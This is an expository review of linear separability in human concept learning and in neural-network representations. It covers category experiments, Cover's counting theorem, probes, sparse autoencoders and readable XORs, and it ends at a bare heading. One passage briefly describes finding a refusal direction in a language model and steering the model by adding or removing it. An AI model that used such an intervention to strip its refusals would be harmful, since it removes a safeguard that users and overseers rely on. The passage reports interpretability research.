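Wattenmaker, Dewey, Murphy and Medin (1986), in *Linear separability and concept learning*, tested this idea by giving some participants a hint about what a category meant. Waldmann and colleagues describe two of the cases. In the first, people learned an LS category with features that seem largely unrelated, such as "easy to grasp" and "made of metal". One group received the hint that the category concerned whether an object would work as a hammer, and learned much more readily than a group without the hint, presumably because each feature now counted for or against the object working as a hammer.

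In the second case, participants learned to tell house painters from construction workers. The researchers compared Type IV, the linearly separable two-out-of-three problem, with Type II, which is exclusive-or (XOR) with an irrelevant third feature. Without a hint, people found Type IV easier, the reverse of the usual order with geometric figures. They could add up the features typical of each occupation.

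The researchers then told some participants that painters may work on interiors or exteriors. In the NLS version, some painters worked inside all year round, while others worked outside but not in winter. Neither the place nor the season identified a painter, but the hint explained why certain combinations went together. With the hint, people found the NLS version easier.

These results do not show exactly how the knowledge helped. People already associate hammers with metal, for example, so participants may have started with useful associations and then learned in the ordinary way. Waldmann and colleagues point out that a network model could represent this by starting with weights from earlier learning.

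### Judging people and judging objects

Wattenmaker and Schwertz (1993), in *Linear Separability as a Constraint on Information Integration*, proposed that adding up features comes more naturally when people judge other people than when they judge objects. People easily reconcile contradictory information about a person, such as being both happy and sad, so one atypical trait need not rule someone out of a category. Traits are also open to interpretation, so it is easier to see several of them as evidence of the same quality. With objects, people can more easily think of specific examples to compare, and these comparisons may depend on how the features fit together.

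Wattenmaker and Schwertz first ran six sorting experiments. Participants read eight descriptions and put four in each of two named categories. Every description had three features typical of one category and one typical of the other. In the first experiment, 34 participants sorted descriptions of people into extroverts and non-extroverts, and descriptions of objects into good hammers and other objects. One of the people described was lively, talkative and friendly, but timid. One object was easy to grasp, had a flat surface and weighed two pounds, but was five feet long.

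Someone who counts typical features would call the timid person an extrovert and the five-foot object a good hammer. People sorted all eight descriptions this way in 77 percent of social sorts but only 35 percent of object sorts. The other five experiments, which used different categories, had gaps of 22 to 50 percentage points in the same direction. Many participants said they had added up typical features when sorting people, but few said so about objects. Some said instead that how much one feature of an object mattered depended on another. For example, a heavy object was acceptable if it was easy to grasp.

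Wattenmaker and Schwertz concluded that linear separability constrains social classification but not object classification. Their sorting results support a narrower claim, that people added up several features more often for social materials. The results do not show that people preferred categories that are not linearly separable for objects, because some participants sorted the objects by a single feature, which also produces linearly separable categories.

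People did sometimes add up the features of objects. The rate of additive sorting for hammers was 35 percent, while random sorting would produce that result less than 2 percent of the time, since there are 70 ways to put four of the eight descriptions in one category and four in the other. The rate was also much higher than in the cartoon-animal experiments described earlier, where people almost never sorted by overall resemblance. The category names may have helped people see what the features were evidence of.

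In a seventh experiment, Wattenmaker and Schwertz had 152 students learn either an LS or an NLS structure, with eight items described by four features each. For some students, the items were active and passive people, with features such as "talkative" and "thoughtful". For others, they were predators and prey, with features such as "muscular" and "armored". Training ended after two consecutive error-free blocks or after 16 blocks.

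| Average errors | Social materials | Object materials |
|---|---|---|
| LS structure | 16.24 | 30.79 |
| NLS structure | 28.70 | 24.03 |

Social materials nearly halved errors on the linearly separable structure but increased them on the nonlinearly separable one, so the results can't be explained by descriptions of people being easier to remember alone. The decrease was large, about one standard deviation. The increase was less than half a standard deviation and only just reached significance.

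Comparing the LS structure with the NLS one is harder because the researchers did not match them on similarity. Counting shared features gives structure ratios of about 1.23 for the LS structure and 1.32 for the NLS one, so similarity favored the NLS structure and may have produced its advantage with animals. But each structure was the same for both kinds of material, so this mismatch cannot explain why the order reversed. The students who learned the LS structure with social materials made the fewest errors, despite its lower ratio.

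### Domains or specific knowledge

Wattenmaker expanded this work in a longer article, *Knowledge structures and linear separability* (1995), whose seven sorting experiments produced 201 additive sorts with social materials and 97 with objects. *Domains, Knowledge Structures, and Integration Strategies* (Wattenmaker, 1995), a shorter paper, tested whether the difference would persist with less favorable materials. Fifty people sorted descriptions of social events, such as rock concerts and poetry readings, which seem more concrete than personality traits. They sorted events additively 48 percent of the time and objects 12 percent. Another 96 people sorted objects into more abstract categories, such as fragile or valuable. This raised the rate for objects to 54 percent, but the rate for social categories was still higher, at 80 percent.

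The rates behind these averages varied widely. Only 29 percent of the sorts were additive for rock concerts and poetry readings, compared with 67 percent for valuable and non-valuable objects among people who sorted them first. The two figures come from different experiments, but they suggest that the distinction between people and things does not fully explain the results. Wattenmaker, Filak and Mendoza (2000), in *Domains, Knowledge, and Constraints on Classification*, also found differences within the social domain. People grouped descriptions by family resemblance more readily when the categories were traits than when they were occupations or events.

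Waldmann and colleagues argue that people were using specific knowledge about the features, not a general way of thinking about other people. They note that Wattenmaker found no advantage for linearly separable categories in two other experiments, which used arbitrary social features. If social categories in general encouraged people to add up features, an advantage should have appeared there too. People may need to know what features like "talkative" and "timid" are evidence of before they can add them up.

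### The same features as causes or effects

Waldmann and colleagues tested whether knowledge could influence learning without familiar features. They taught people about invented causes and effects, and used the instructions to change which were the causes and which were the effects. Participants could then see the same items and receive the same feedback but hold different beliefs about how the features arose.

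Suppose a virus of strength C produces several symptoms. The strength of symptom i is

Eᵢ = wᵢC + Uᵢ,

where wᵢ is how strongly the virus affects that symptom and Uᵢ is random variation. If the random variations are independent of one another and of C, the covariance between symptoms 1 and 2 is w₁w₂ times the variance of C. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. If some patients have a strong form of the virus and others a weak form, the first group will tend to have strong symptoms and the second weak ones. The symptoms are then correlated within the disease category, although none of them causes another. If the virus is equally strong in every patient, the variance of C is zero and the correlation disappears.

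Now suppose that the three features are causes of a single effect:

E = w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + w₃C₃ + U.

Apart from the random term, this is a weighted sum, so a cutoff on E produces linearly separable categories. The equation doesn't imply that the causes are correlated. People who think of the features as causes should therefore expect to add them up, while people who think of them as effects of one varying cause should expect them to be all strong or all weak.

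The main experiments again used Types II and IV, with features that could be high or low. In the LS version, items in the target category had mostly high features. In the NLS version, the target category included both the item with three high features and the item with three low ones, as would be expected if the features had a common cause that varied.

In the third experiment, 80 students learned about imaginary moon stones that varied in color, spot size and smoothness. Half the students read that some stones contained a substance called zork, which affected their appearance. The other half read that the appearance of some stones made squirrels' pupils dilate. When zork caused the features, students averaged 32.95 errors on the LS structure and 18.80 on the NLS one. When the features caused dilation, the order reversed, and students averaged 28.05 errors on the LS structure and 41.90 on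 the NLS one. Both differences were significant.

Even so, the two stories were about different things, a hidden substance and a reaction in animals. The fourth and fifth experiments removed this difference by using the same drawings throughout. Each drawing showed a stone from Venus surrounded by three colored iron bars, which either pointed at the stone or lay sideways to it. The table shows the average errors in groups of ten students, all of whom knew which orientation went with strong magnetism.

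| What the instructions said | Answer "yes" for | LS errors | NLS errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic stones turn the bars | Strong or weak magnets | 29.4 | 16.2 |
| The bars magnetize the stones | Strong or weak magnets | 7.5 | 34.9 |
| Magnetic stones turn the bars | Strong magnets only | 2.6 | 43.8 |

In the first and third rows, the stone is the common cause and the bars show its effects, but the magnet's strength varies within the "yes" category in only one of them. When it varies, people should expect "yes" stones to have either all three bars pointing at them or all three lying sideways. When only strong magnets count as "yes", people should expect most of the bars to point at a "yes" stone. This change reversed which structure was easier to learn.

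The groups were small, and the NLS advantage in the first row was not significant by itself, but the interaction between the causal story and the category structure was. This interaction was also significant in the first experiment, where the features were body signs such as pallor and sweating. Students in that experiment found the two structures about equally hard when a virus caused the signs, but found the LS structure much easier when the signs caused an emotional response in observers.

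The LS error rate in the last row is very low partly because the instructions told students that strong magnets made the bars point at the stone and that they should say "yes" to strong magnets. Students could almost work out the LS rule before seeing any drawings. But ten other students who learned the LS structure without knowing what the orientations meant still averaged only 7.4 errors, compared with 40.0 for the corresponding NLS group.

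In the first, third and fourth experiments, people made more errors on the NLS structure in the first block, even when the features were effects of a common cause. The NLS structure became easier for these groups only after one or more further blocks. Waldmann and colleagues conclude that people used the causal story as a starting hypothesis and worked out the details from feedback.

In the second experiment, people also seemed to infer, without being told, that a cause varied. The items had two features, each with four levels of intensity. In the target category, the levels always matched, while in the other category high levels of one feature went with low levels of the other. Students averaged 26.0 errors when the features were symptoms of a virus and 45.4 when they caused an emotional response. Telling other students that the virus or response could vary in strength made no significant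 difference.

### Consequences for the constraint

These reversals are a problem for any model that learns only from the items and the feedback. Prototype models, exemplar models and standard networks would treat the two causal stories as the same task. A model could reproduce the results by giving more weight to combinations of features when the features are effects of a varying cause. But Waldmann and colleagues argue that choosing those weights in advance would require analyzing causes and effects, which these models can't do.

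A varying common cause makes people expect correlated features, which an LS category can also contain, so the experiments do not show that people respond to linear separability as such. Waldmann and colleagues do not think the distinction between LS and NLS categories is psychologically basic. They used an NLS structure because people needed the correlation to learn it.

Whether LS or NLS categories are easier to learn therefore depends on their content. Rosedahl and Ashby cite the 1986 experiments as evidence that separability may matter for some learning strategies but not others. Wattenmaker and Schwertz similarly suggest defining general constraints on learning in terms of how knowledge and category structure interact, rather than treating one structure as always easier.

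Using geometric figures may also affect which structure is easier to learn. Waldmann and colleagues suggest that people have little reason to add up arbitrary features such as being a square or a circle. This could partly explain why Type II is usually easier than Type IV. Nobody has shown how much it contributed to the NLS advantage that Levering and colleagues found with matched structures, but the result might differ if the same figures' features all counted as evidence for the same thing.

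## Why separability depends on the features chosen

People can also bring their own features to a task. Someone looking at a house with a white wall and a black door may notice the two colors, or only that they differ. This matters because whether a pair of categories is linearly separable (LS) or non-linearly separable (NLS) depends on the features used to describe the items.

### Turning an NLS category into an LS one

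No weighted sum of two features can implement exclusive-or (XOR). Now describe each item by a third number as well, the product x₁x₂, which is 1 for the item 11 and 0 for the other three. The sum

x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

is 1 for the items in one category, 10 and 01, and 0 for those in the other, 00 and 11, so a cutoff of ½ sorts all four. Geometrically, the items were the corners of a flat square, and the new feature lifts one corner out of the plane. The diagonals of the square then no longer cross, so the convex hulls of the two categories no longer meet.

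Adding one product, black × square, also makes the NLS structure with three items per category linearly separable. Its original features were shape, size and shading. Suppose a figure gets 1 point if it is large, loses 1 if it is black, and gains 2 if it is a black square. Every member of B then scores 1, and the members of A score 0 or −1. A person who saw black squares as a distinct kind of figure could therefore learn this structure by adding up features.

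*Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) describes the general method, which is to multiply features together, treat each product as a new coordinate, and look for a plane in the larger space. That plane corresponds to a curved surface in the original space. The larger space requires more weights. With ten features, a linear boundary takes 11 numbers (ten weights and a cutoff), while a boundary that also uses squares and pairwise products takes 66. When features have only two values, adding every possible product makes any category linearly separable, including the odd-or-even category with three features.

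A new description can also make an LS category NLS. For example, if pictures have two panels, each black or white, a category might contain those whose right panel is black. When the features are the colors of the two panels, the right panel's color alone determines membership. But someone could describe the same pictures, with no loss of information, by the left panel's color and whether the panels differ. The category is then XOR, because the right panel is black when the left is black and the panels match, or when the left is white and they differ.

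Stretching, shifting or rotating the feature space preserves separability, because a weighted sum of the new features is still a weighted sum of the old ones. Rotation can turn a rule about one feature into a rule about two, which may be harder for people to find, but it cannot make an LS category NLS. Only a nonlinear transformation, or adding or removing features, can do that.

If a theorist could add features freely, the linear separability constraint would predict nothing, because any category that people learned easily would be linearly separable under some set of features. To test the constraint, researchers need to identify the features people use without relying on how easily they learned the category.

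### Counting the separable splits

Adding features makes separability more likely, even when the features are unrelated to the categories. Cover's counting theorem, published in its best-known form in 1965, gives the exact number of ways a flat boundary can split N points in d dimensions into two groups. The points must be in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on a line, and in three dimensions also that no four lie in a plane.

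Four points in a plane can illustrate the proof in Orhan's (2014) *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*. A straight line can split three points in all eight possible ways. After a fourth point is added, each of these splits gives at least one split of the four. It gives two if the line can pass through the new point without changing how it divides the others, because a tiny shift then puts the new point on either side. A line that must pass through a given point has one less way to move, so there are six such splits, the same number as for three points in one dimension. The total is 8 + 6 = 14 of the 16 possible splits, which matches the count given earlier for two yes/no features.

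Repeating this argument gives a general formula, in which each term in parentheses counts the ways to choose that many things from N − 1:

number of LS splits = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d)].

Dividing by the total number of splits, 2ᴺ, gives the chance that a random split is linearly separable. This equals the chance of getting at most d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin.

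| Points in general position | 1 dimension | 2 dimensions | 3 dimensions | 5 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 19% | 50% | 81% | 100% |
| 12 | 0.6% | 3% | 11% | 50% |

If N points are in general position in a space with at least N − 1 dimensions, every split of them into two categories is linearly separable. Three such points form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron, and a flat cut can separate any group of corners of such a figure from the rest. In d dimensions, the chance that a random split is linearly separable is exactly one half when there are 2(d + 1) points. When d is large, this chance drops steeply from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the number of points rises past 2(d + 1).

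Reed and Marks (1999) warn in *Neural Smithing* that the number of LS splits can be much lower when the points are not in general position. The eight combinations of three yes/no features are an example, because they form the corners of a cube, and many sets of four corners lie in one plane. The formula gives 128 LS splits for eight points in three dimensions, but the cube has only 104.

### Everyday categories in two to five dimensions

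Experiments with invented categories do not show whether the categories people already have are linearly separable. Ruts, Storms and Hampton (2004) used Flemish materials to test eight pairs of natural categories, such as birds and mammals, and five pairs of artifact categories, such as clothing and accessories. They compared only related categories, because a boundary between vehicles and sewing gear would be too easy to find.

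The method had several steps:

- Some people listed members of each category, and others listed its features. Each pair of categories had between 48 and 85 members in total.
- Four to eight people filled in a large table for each pair, marking whether each feature applied to each item. A table took about 90 to 120 minutes.
- The researchers added up these answers and correlated every item's features with every other item's, which gave a measure of similarity.
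- A technique called multidimensional scaling placed the items in two, three, four and five dimensions, so that similar items lay close together.
- In each of these spaces, a logistic regression looked for the flat boundary that best predicted category membership.

In the first experiment, the researchers assigned each item to the category for which people had listed it most often. Some of the assignments were odd. For example, more people had listed whales as fish than as mammals, perhaps because the Flemish word for whale, "walvis", contains the word for fish. For the second experiment, the researchers therefore asked 11 people to choose the better of the two categories for every item, and used the majority's choice.

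| Categories | Perfectly separable in the first experiment | Perfectly separable in the second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Seven pairs of animal or plant categories | In 2 to 5 dimensions | In 2 to 5 dimensions |
| Fruits and vegetables | Only in 5 dimensions | Only in 5 dimensions |
| Vehicles and construction machines | Never | In 4 and 5 dimensions |
| Four other artifact pairs | Never | Never |

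In the first experiment, most pairs of artifact categories were close to linearly separable in five dimensions, with at least 95 percent of items on the correct side of the boundary. Kitchen utensils and tableware were the hardest pair to separate. In two dimensions, the best boundary classified 73 percent of them correctly, compared with 57 percent from labeling every item a kitchen utensil.

Some artifacts belong to both categories in a pair, such as a bucket, which is useful for both cleaning and gardening. But artifact pairs still failed the test when the researchers left out every item that people had listed under both categories. Disagreement among participants was probably not the cause either, since the 11 people in the second experiment mostly made the same choices.

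A more likely explanation is that people classify artifacts largely by what they are for. A wooden spoon resembles a soup spoon, but one is for cooking and the other for eating. Hampton, Storms and colleagues found in *Feature integration in natural language concepts* that an artifact's current function influenced how people categorized it more than its appearance or its originally intended function did. A similarity measure that gives function no special weight can place objects with different uses close together. Giving function more weight might make the same categories linearly separable.

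Having too many dimensions does not explain the success with natural categories. In a plane, a line can split the 75 birds and mammals in only 5,552 of roughly 38 sextillion possible ways. Ruts and colleagues also tried 2,475 random assignments of items to categories, each in two to five dimensions, and their method always predicted these less accurately than the real categories. A more serious concern is that people listed the features while thinking about the categories themselves, so the list would naturally include features that set birds apart from mammals.

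The separability of two categories is also weak evidence that people tell them apart by adding up features. Fruits and vegetables were LS in five dimensions, but Storms and several co-authors found that similarity to the nearest known example, not to a prototype, best predicted how people classified unfamiliar plant foods. The NLS artifact pairs are harder to reconcile with a strict constraint, because if the estimated spaces are accurate, ordinary adults have learned many categories that no weighted sum of features can separate.

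### When features outnumber items

In *Using Support Vector Machines to Determine Linear Separability*, Van Rensbergen, Ameel and colleagues (2012) worked with the features directly instead of first reducing them to a few dimensions. They used a linear support vector machine, a program that looks for the flat boundary with the widest gap between it and the nearest items on either side. They saw an advantage in using every dimension in the data, because nobody has to decide how many to keep.

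The first study tested pairs of categories with 61 to 85 members and 30 to 51 features. Some natural categories were linearly separable, but no artifact categories were. The second study described 129 animals in five categories with 764 features, and 166 artifacts in six categories with 1,295 features. This time, all the animal categories were linearly separable from one another except fish and mammals, and so were most of the artifact categories. Accuracy reached 98.78 percent for animals and 99.29 percent for artifacts.

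Artifacts may have become easier to separate because the longer list contained features that matter, such as what each object is for. But by Cover's count, adding features unrelated to the categories would also make them easier to separate. For 129 animals in general position, 128 dimensions make every split LS, including a random one. Even the first study had enough features for this to be a concern. With 75 items and 45 features, about 98 percent of random splits would be LS, compared with less than 1 percent for 85 items and 30 features.

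According to the website 37steps, Cover's reasoning treats all possible labelings as equally probable, which never holds in practice. Real categories tend to group similar things together. The random case is still a useful baseline, because a result that would also occur with random labels is not evidence that the categories have a linear structure.

For this reason, researchers need to test the boundary on items that weren't used to fit it. They could fit the boundary to 116 of the 129 animals, check how it classifies the other 13, and repeat this until every animal has been held out once. If the labels were random, the boundary could still sort the 116 perfectly, but it would do no better than guessing on the held-out animals. High accuracy on the held-out animals would show that the features carry information about the categories and that a weighted sum can use it.

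Cover analyzed why perfect sorting of old items is such weak evidence about new ones. A new item is ambiguous if one boundary that sorts all the old items puts it in A and another puts it in B. When there are no more old items than dimensions, every new item in general position is ambiguous. With 75 old items in five dimensions, a new item would be ambiguous for only about 7 percent of the LS splits. Cover left out the tendency of real categories to cluster and training methods that place the boundary midway between categories, both of which help in practice. A support vector machine benefits from both, so it can predict well despite the ambiguity, but only a test on new items can show whether it does.

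Van Rensbergen and colleagues do not state whether they measured accuracy on held-out items. Their percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of the 129 animals or 166 artifacts, which suggests that they averaged several runs or tested on part of the data. The exception for fish and mammals also suggests that they did more than search for a boundary, since 764 features should have been enough to separate any two groups unless many were redundant. If the accuracy figures come from held-out items, they are good evidence that weighted sums of features predict category membership. They would still not settle whether the categories are LS in the strict sense, because a boundary can misplace a new whale even when another boundary would sort every animal correctly.

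### Estimating the features people use

The constraint concerns the psychological space in which people classify things, and people do not classify a robin by consulting 764 features. Researchers have to infer this space from behavior. They can ask people how similar pairs of items look, or record how often people mistake one item for another. Multidimensional scaling then searches for an arrangement of points whose distances match these data as closely as possible. A measure called stress quantifies the remaining mismatch. Adding dimensions reduces stress but also makes it easier to fit noise, which is one reason Ruts and colleagues stopped at five.

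In *Concept Formation in Dimensional Spaces*, Gärdenfors and Holmqvist estimated such a space before their main experiments. They used computer drawings of seashells whose shape depended on three numbers: how openly the shell spiraled, how quickly it extended along its axis and how quickly its opening widened. Pilot studies indicated that people also perceived the shells in three dimensions. However, the perceived distances between shells did not match the distances between their numbers, so the researchers used the perceived distances to compare theories of categorization.

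They also criticized earlier research on figures made of a horizontal and a vertical line for describing the figures by the lengths of the two lines. In their view, people were more likely to perceive a figure's proportions and overall size. The choice of dimensions can determine whether categories are LS. Suppose "small" figures are those for which the two lengths multiply to 4 or less. Figures measuring 1 by 4 and 4 by 1 are both small, but the figure halfway between them, 2.5 by 2.5, is not, since its product is 6.25, so no weighted sum of the lengths can separate small figures from large ones. If the product is itself one of the dimensions, a single cutoff on it separates them.

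Roark, Plaut and Holt argue that researchers usually assume a direct, linear relationship between the physical dimensions they vary and the dimensions learners perceive. They tested the consequences with a neural network that learned to represent its inputs before it learned any categories. The regularities in those earlier inputs affected how the network represented the experimenter's dimensions, which could severely restrict the categories it learned well. These were simulations, so they cannot establish how any particular group of people perceived the items. But people with different experience could plausibly find different categories easy to learn, even when they see the same items.

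This problem affects studies with continuous dimensions, such as the width and angle of stripes, more than studies with two-valued features. With continuous dimensions, a boundary that is straight on the researcher's graph may be curved in psychological space. But however people perceive the difference between large and small, a two-valued size feature still has only two values, and a weighted sum can adjust for the distance between them. The three-against-three structures therefore keep their LS and NLS labels unless people add a combined feature, such as "black square", or ignore one of the original features. The similarity ratings that Kurtz collected suggest that people may well combine features, but those ratings came after training, so they may reflect what people had learned instead of the features they started with.

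### Convexity and separability

Gärdenfors and Holmqvist make the related suggestion that each natural category is a convex region of a conceptual space, their term for a space whose dimensions are qualities such as color or weight. A region is convex if everything between any two of its members is also a member. If two shades are both red, for example, every shade between them should be red too.

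Prototype models divide the space into convex regions with flat boundaries, an arrangement called a Voronoi tessellation. Some categories are broader than others. For example, "duck" covers a greater variety of birds than "ostrich". To account for this, Gärdenfors and Holmqvist represent each prototype by a circle instead of a point, with a larger circle for a more varied category. This moves the boundaries but leaves them straight.

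If two categories occupy convex regions that do not overlap, any finite set of items from one is linearly separable from any finite set from the other. But a convex category may not be linearly separable from everything outside it. Lukewarm water, for example, is a convex category because it covers an unbroken range of temperatures. One cutoff separates it from cold water and another separates it from hot water, but no single cutoff separates it from both.

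A category can also be linearly separable from another without being convex. Suppose a machine signals faults with loud sounds that are either very high or very low in pitch, and all its normal sounds are quiet. A loudness cutoff perfectly separates the fault signals from the normal sounds. But the fault signals do not form a convex region, because a loud sound of medium pitch lies between two fault signals without being one.

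Convexity, like separability, depends on how the objects are described. Small figures form a convex category when the dimensions are proportion and size, but not when the dimensions are the lengths of the two lines. In a 1999 study using photographs of containers, Malt and colleagues found that objects with the same name, such as "bottle" or "jar", did not form convex regions. This result may also depend on the dimensions used, because they tested only two-dimensional spaces, where containers that differ on a third dimension can end up side by side.

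## What it means for a concept to be a linear direction in a neural network

A neural network also redescribes its inputs. Each layer turns the numbers from the layer before into new ones, the activations of its units, and categories that are non-linearly separable (NLS) in the inputs may become linearly separable (LS) in later layers. Researchers often find that a weighted sum of activations identifies a concept, such as positive sentiment, and call the concept a linear direction. This can mean several things, and one can be true without the others.

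### Separating, tracking and steering

The activations in one layer are a list of numbers, h = (h₁, …, h_d), which marks a point in that layer's activation space. In LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from 2023, d is 5,120, and each layer has a separate list for every token (a word or piece of a word). A linear direction is a vector v in this space, and the projection v·h is a weighted sum of the activations. Three claims about v are easy to confuse:

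- **Separating:** A linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the activations, can use v and a cutoff to tell examples of the concept from non-examples.
- **Tracking:** The projection on v rises with the strength of the concept.
- **Steering:** Adding a multiple of v to the activations changes the network's output as if the concept were stronger.

A direction can separate examples of a concept from non-examples, track the concept's strength, or change the output when used for steering, and small invented networks show that it can do some of these without the others. If concept strengths of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give projections of 0, 5, 3 and 4, a cutoff of 1 on the projection separates examples from non-examples, but the projection does not track strength. If two units both have an activation equal to the concept's strength, and later layers use only the second, the first unit separates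 and tracks perfectly, but changing it has no effect on the output. Steering can also work along a direction that neither separates nor tracks. If the activations are always (s, 0), where s is the concept's strength, and the output is h₁ + h₂, then adding (0, 1) raises the output just as a stronger concept would, even though the second unit is always 0 before steering and so carries no information about the concept.

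Separation can also be too fragile for the network to use. When two features are merely separable, examples can lie arbitrarily close to the cutoff on both sides, and then even another layer may be unable to make "both features are present" linearly separable. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) therefore propose a stricter standard for yes/no features, which requires a weighted sum to come within a small error of 1 whenever the feature is present and of 0 whenever it is absent.

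The best direction for reading a concept may also differ from the best one for adding it. Suppose two units have activations (c, c + u), where c is the strength of the concept and u the strength of an unrelated one. Strengthening the concept moves the activations along (1, 1), but the weights that read it are (1, 0), because u doesn't affect the first unit. Adding (1, 0) would raise c by 1 but leave c + u the same, so it would lower u by 1. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) treats probes and steering vectors as different mathematical objects for this reason, although computers store both as lists of d numbers.

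### Concept activation vectors

Concept activation vectors, which researchers first used with image classifiers, start from a concept that a person has chosen. To find out whether stripes matter to a network's idea of a zebra, a researcher would:

- Collect pictures with stripes and comparison pictures without them.
- Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
- Train a linear probe to separate the two sets.
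- Take the probe's weights as the concept activation vector. It is perpendicular to the boundary and points toward the striped pictures.
- For each of many zebra pictures, calculate whether the network's score for "zebra" would rise if the activations moved a tiny step along the vector.

If the score would rise for 90 percent of the zebra pictures, the network seems to use stripes as evidence for a zebra. Researchers compare this percentage with results from vectors trained on random sets of pictures, which should show no consistent effect.

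The last step tests steering, but only for tiny changes. A large change could produce activations that no real picture would, and the network's response to those may be misleading. The vector also depends on the comparison pictures. If all the striped pictures show animals and none of the comparison pictures do, the vector may partly point toward "animal".

Another common method subtracts the average activations without the concept from the average with it. In an experiment discussed by Yao and colleagues, Arditi and co-authors found a vector for refusal, a language model's tendency to decline requests. They steered the model both by adding this vector and by removing the activations' projection on it. The vector's length matters only for addition, so the two interventions tested somewhat different claims about the vector.

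### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without being told which concepts to find. It is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few active features. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, describe a version with one layer:

- The encoder computes m weighted sums of the activations, where m is usually much larger than d, and sets negative results to zero. This gives a list of feature strengths, z.
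- The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's own direction and adds up the results. Writing the directions as the columns of a matrix D, the rebuilt activations are Dz.
- Training adjusts both sets of weights to minimize |h − Dz|² + λ × (number of nonzero strengths in z).

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many features at once. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a rougher reconstruction. Because the number of active features changes in jumps, researchers use a smoother penalty in training. They then read the texts that activate each feature most strongly and try to identify what those texts have in common.

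A network can represent more features than it has dimensions because a high-dimensional space has room for a huge number of almost perpendicular directions. If only a few features are active at once, they interfere with each other only slightly. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if each one must be readable with a weighted sum.

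In 2024, researchers used sparse autoencoders to find millions of features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and steered the model by fixing the values of some of them (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). The best known feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Steering is evidence that a feature's direction affects the model. Reconstructing the model's activations from these features is weaker evidence, because a sparse autoencoder describes all activations as sums of directions, whether or not the network organizes them that way.

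### How a layer makes exclusive-or linear

Two units are enough to make exclusive-or (XOR) linearly separable. Let f₁ and f₂ be yes/no features with values of 1 or 0, and let the units compute

h₁ = max(0, f₁ + f₂) and h₂ = max(0, f₁ + f₂ − 1).

| f₁, f₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The weighted sum h₁ − 2h₂ equals XOR, so a cutoff of ½ classifies all four items correctly. The second unit is active only when both features are present, so it serves the same purpose as the product x₁x₂ in the previous section. Here the network computes the extra feature instead of a person supplying it.

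A concept can therefore be a linear direction in activation space even if it is not linearly separable in the input features. A layer that adds one linear direction can also remove another. These two units respond identically to (1, 0) and (0, 1), so no probe on them could recover f₁. A layer with more units could keep both directions.

One real example is a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) recounts that linear probes told black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy. But when Nanda and colleagues trained probes in 2023 to tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's, accuracy reached 99 percent in a middle layer. A piece belongs to the current player when its color matches the color whose turn it is, so ownership is an XOR-type combination of color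 and turn. As with the two-panel pictures in the previous section, we could equally call color a combination of ownership and turn, but linear probes read ownership more accurately from this network.

### Do language models make arbitrary XORs readable?

Ownership is useful for predicting moves in Othello, but Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, asked whether large language models (LLMs) also make XORs readable when there is no obvious use for them. Marks took 3,000 statements about which country a city is in, half of them containing "not", put "Alice:" before some and "Bob:" before the others, and recorded LLaMA-2-13B's activations at the final period. On statements left out of their training, linear probes could tell almost perfectly whether a statement had exactly one of two properties, starting with "Alice" and containing "not".

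The baseline is 75 percent rather than 50, because a probe for "Alice" or "not", or both, gives the right XOR answer for three of the four combinations. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, the XOR probe did no better than this baseline. The original result therefore depended on something the model had learned, not just on the size of its activation space.

Replies to the post suggest the effect varies. One person tested a different model and could read each of two features with over 90 percent accuracy, but their XOR with at most 75 percent. Another reported that in Pythia-70m, a small model, accuracy on the XOR exceeded 75 percent only in the last layer and at one point in training.

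The model may produce readable XORs as a side effect of other computations. If it represents "Alice" slightly differently depending on whether "not" is present, a probe can pick up the difference. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes "both present" readable for every pair of features, provided that few features are active at once. XOR is then readable too, because it equals f₁ + f₂ minus twice the value of "both present". But the shuffled model also had random weights and did not show the effect, so the proof cannot fully explain it. Someone replying to Marks passed invented inputs through random layers and found readable XORs only when the inputs contained many copies of each feature.

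Probes could be unreliable if XORs of features can also be read from a network's activations. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for feature a only on examples without feature b. In those examples, a and "a XOR b" always agree, but they always disagree when b is present, so a probe that relied on both equally would then perform at chance. Yet Marks found that a probe for whether a statement was true, trained on statements starting with "Alice:", also worked on those starting with "Bob:". Truth probes transferred less well from statements without "not" to statements with it.

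*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) offers a reason why probes usually avoid the XOR. Newgas trained a small network to compute "both present" for every pair of 100 inputs, and found that weighted sums of its units could approximate any logical combination of two inputs. But reading an XOR took much larger weights than reading a single input, and in Newgas's worked example the weight vector is about 2.4 times as long. Probe training normally penalizes large weights, so it favors the single feature when both fit the data.

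A network can make a combination of features readable only if it has processed those features together. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) took subjects and verbs from different sentences and tested whether they agreed in number. This is an XOR-type problem because the two words must be both singular or both plural. They scored each word with 30 linear probes, then tried to predict agreement from the 60 scores. For the largest model, Pythia-410m, a weighted sum of the scores ranked a matching pair above a non-matching one about 76 percent of the time. A method that could multiply two weighted sums did so about 96 percent of the time. The model had processed the two words in separate sentences, so it could not have computed their agreement.

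### The linear representation hypothesis

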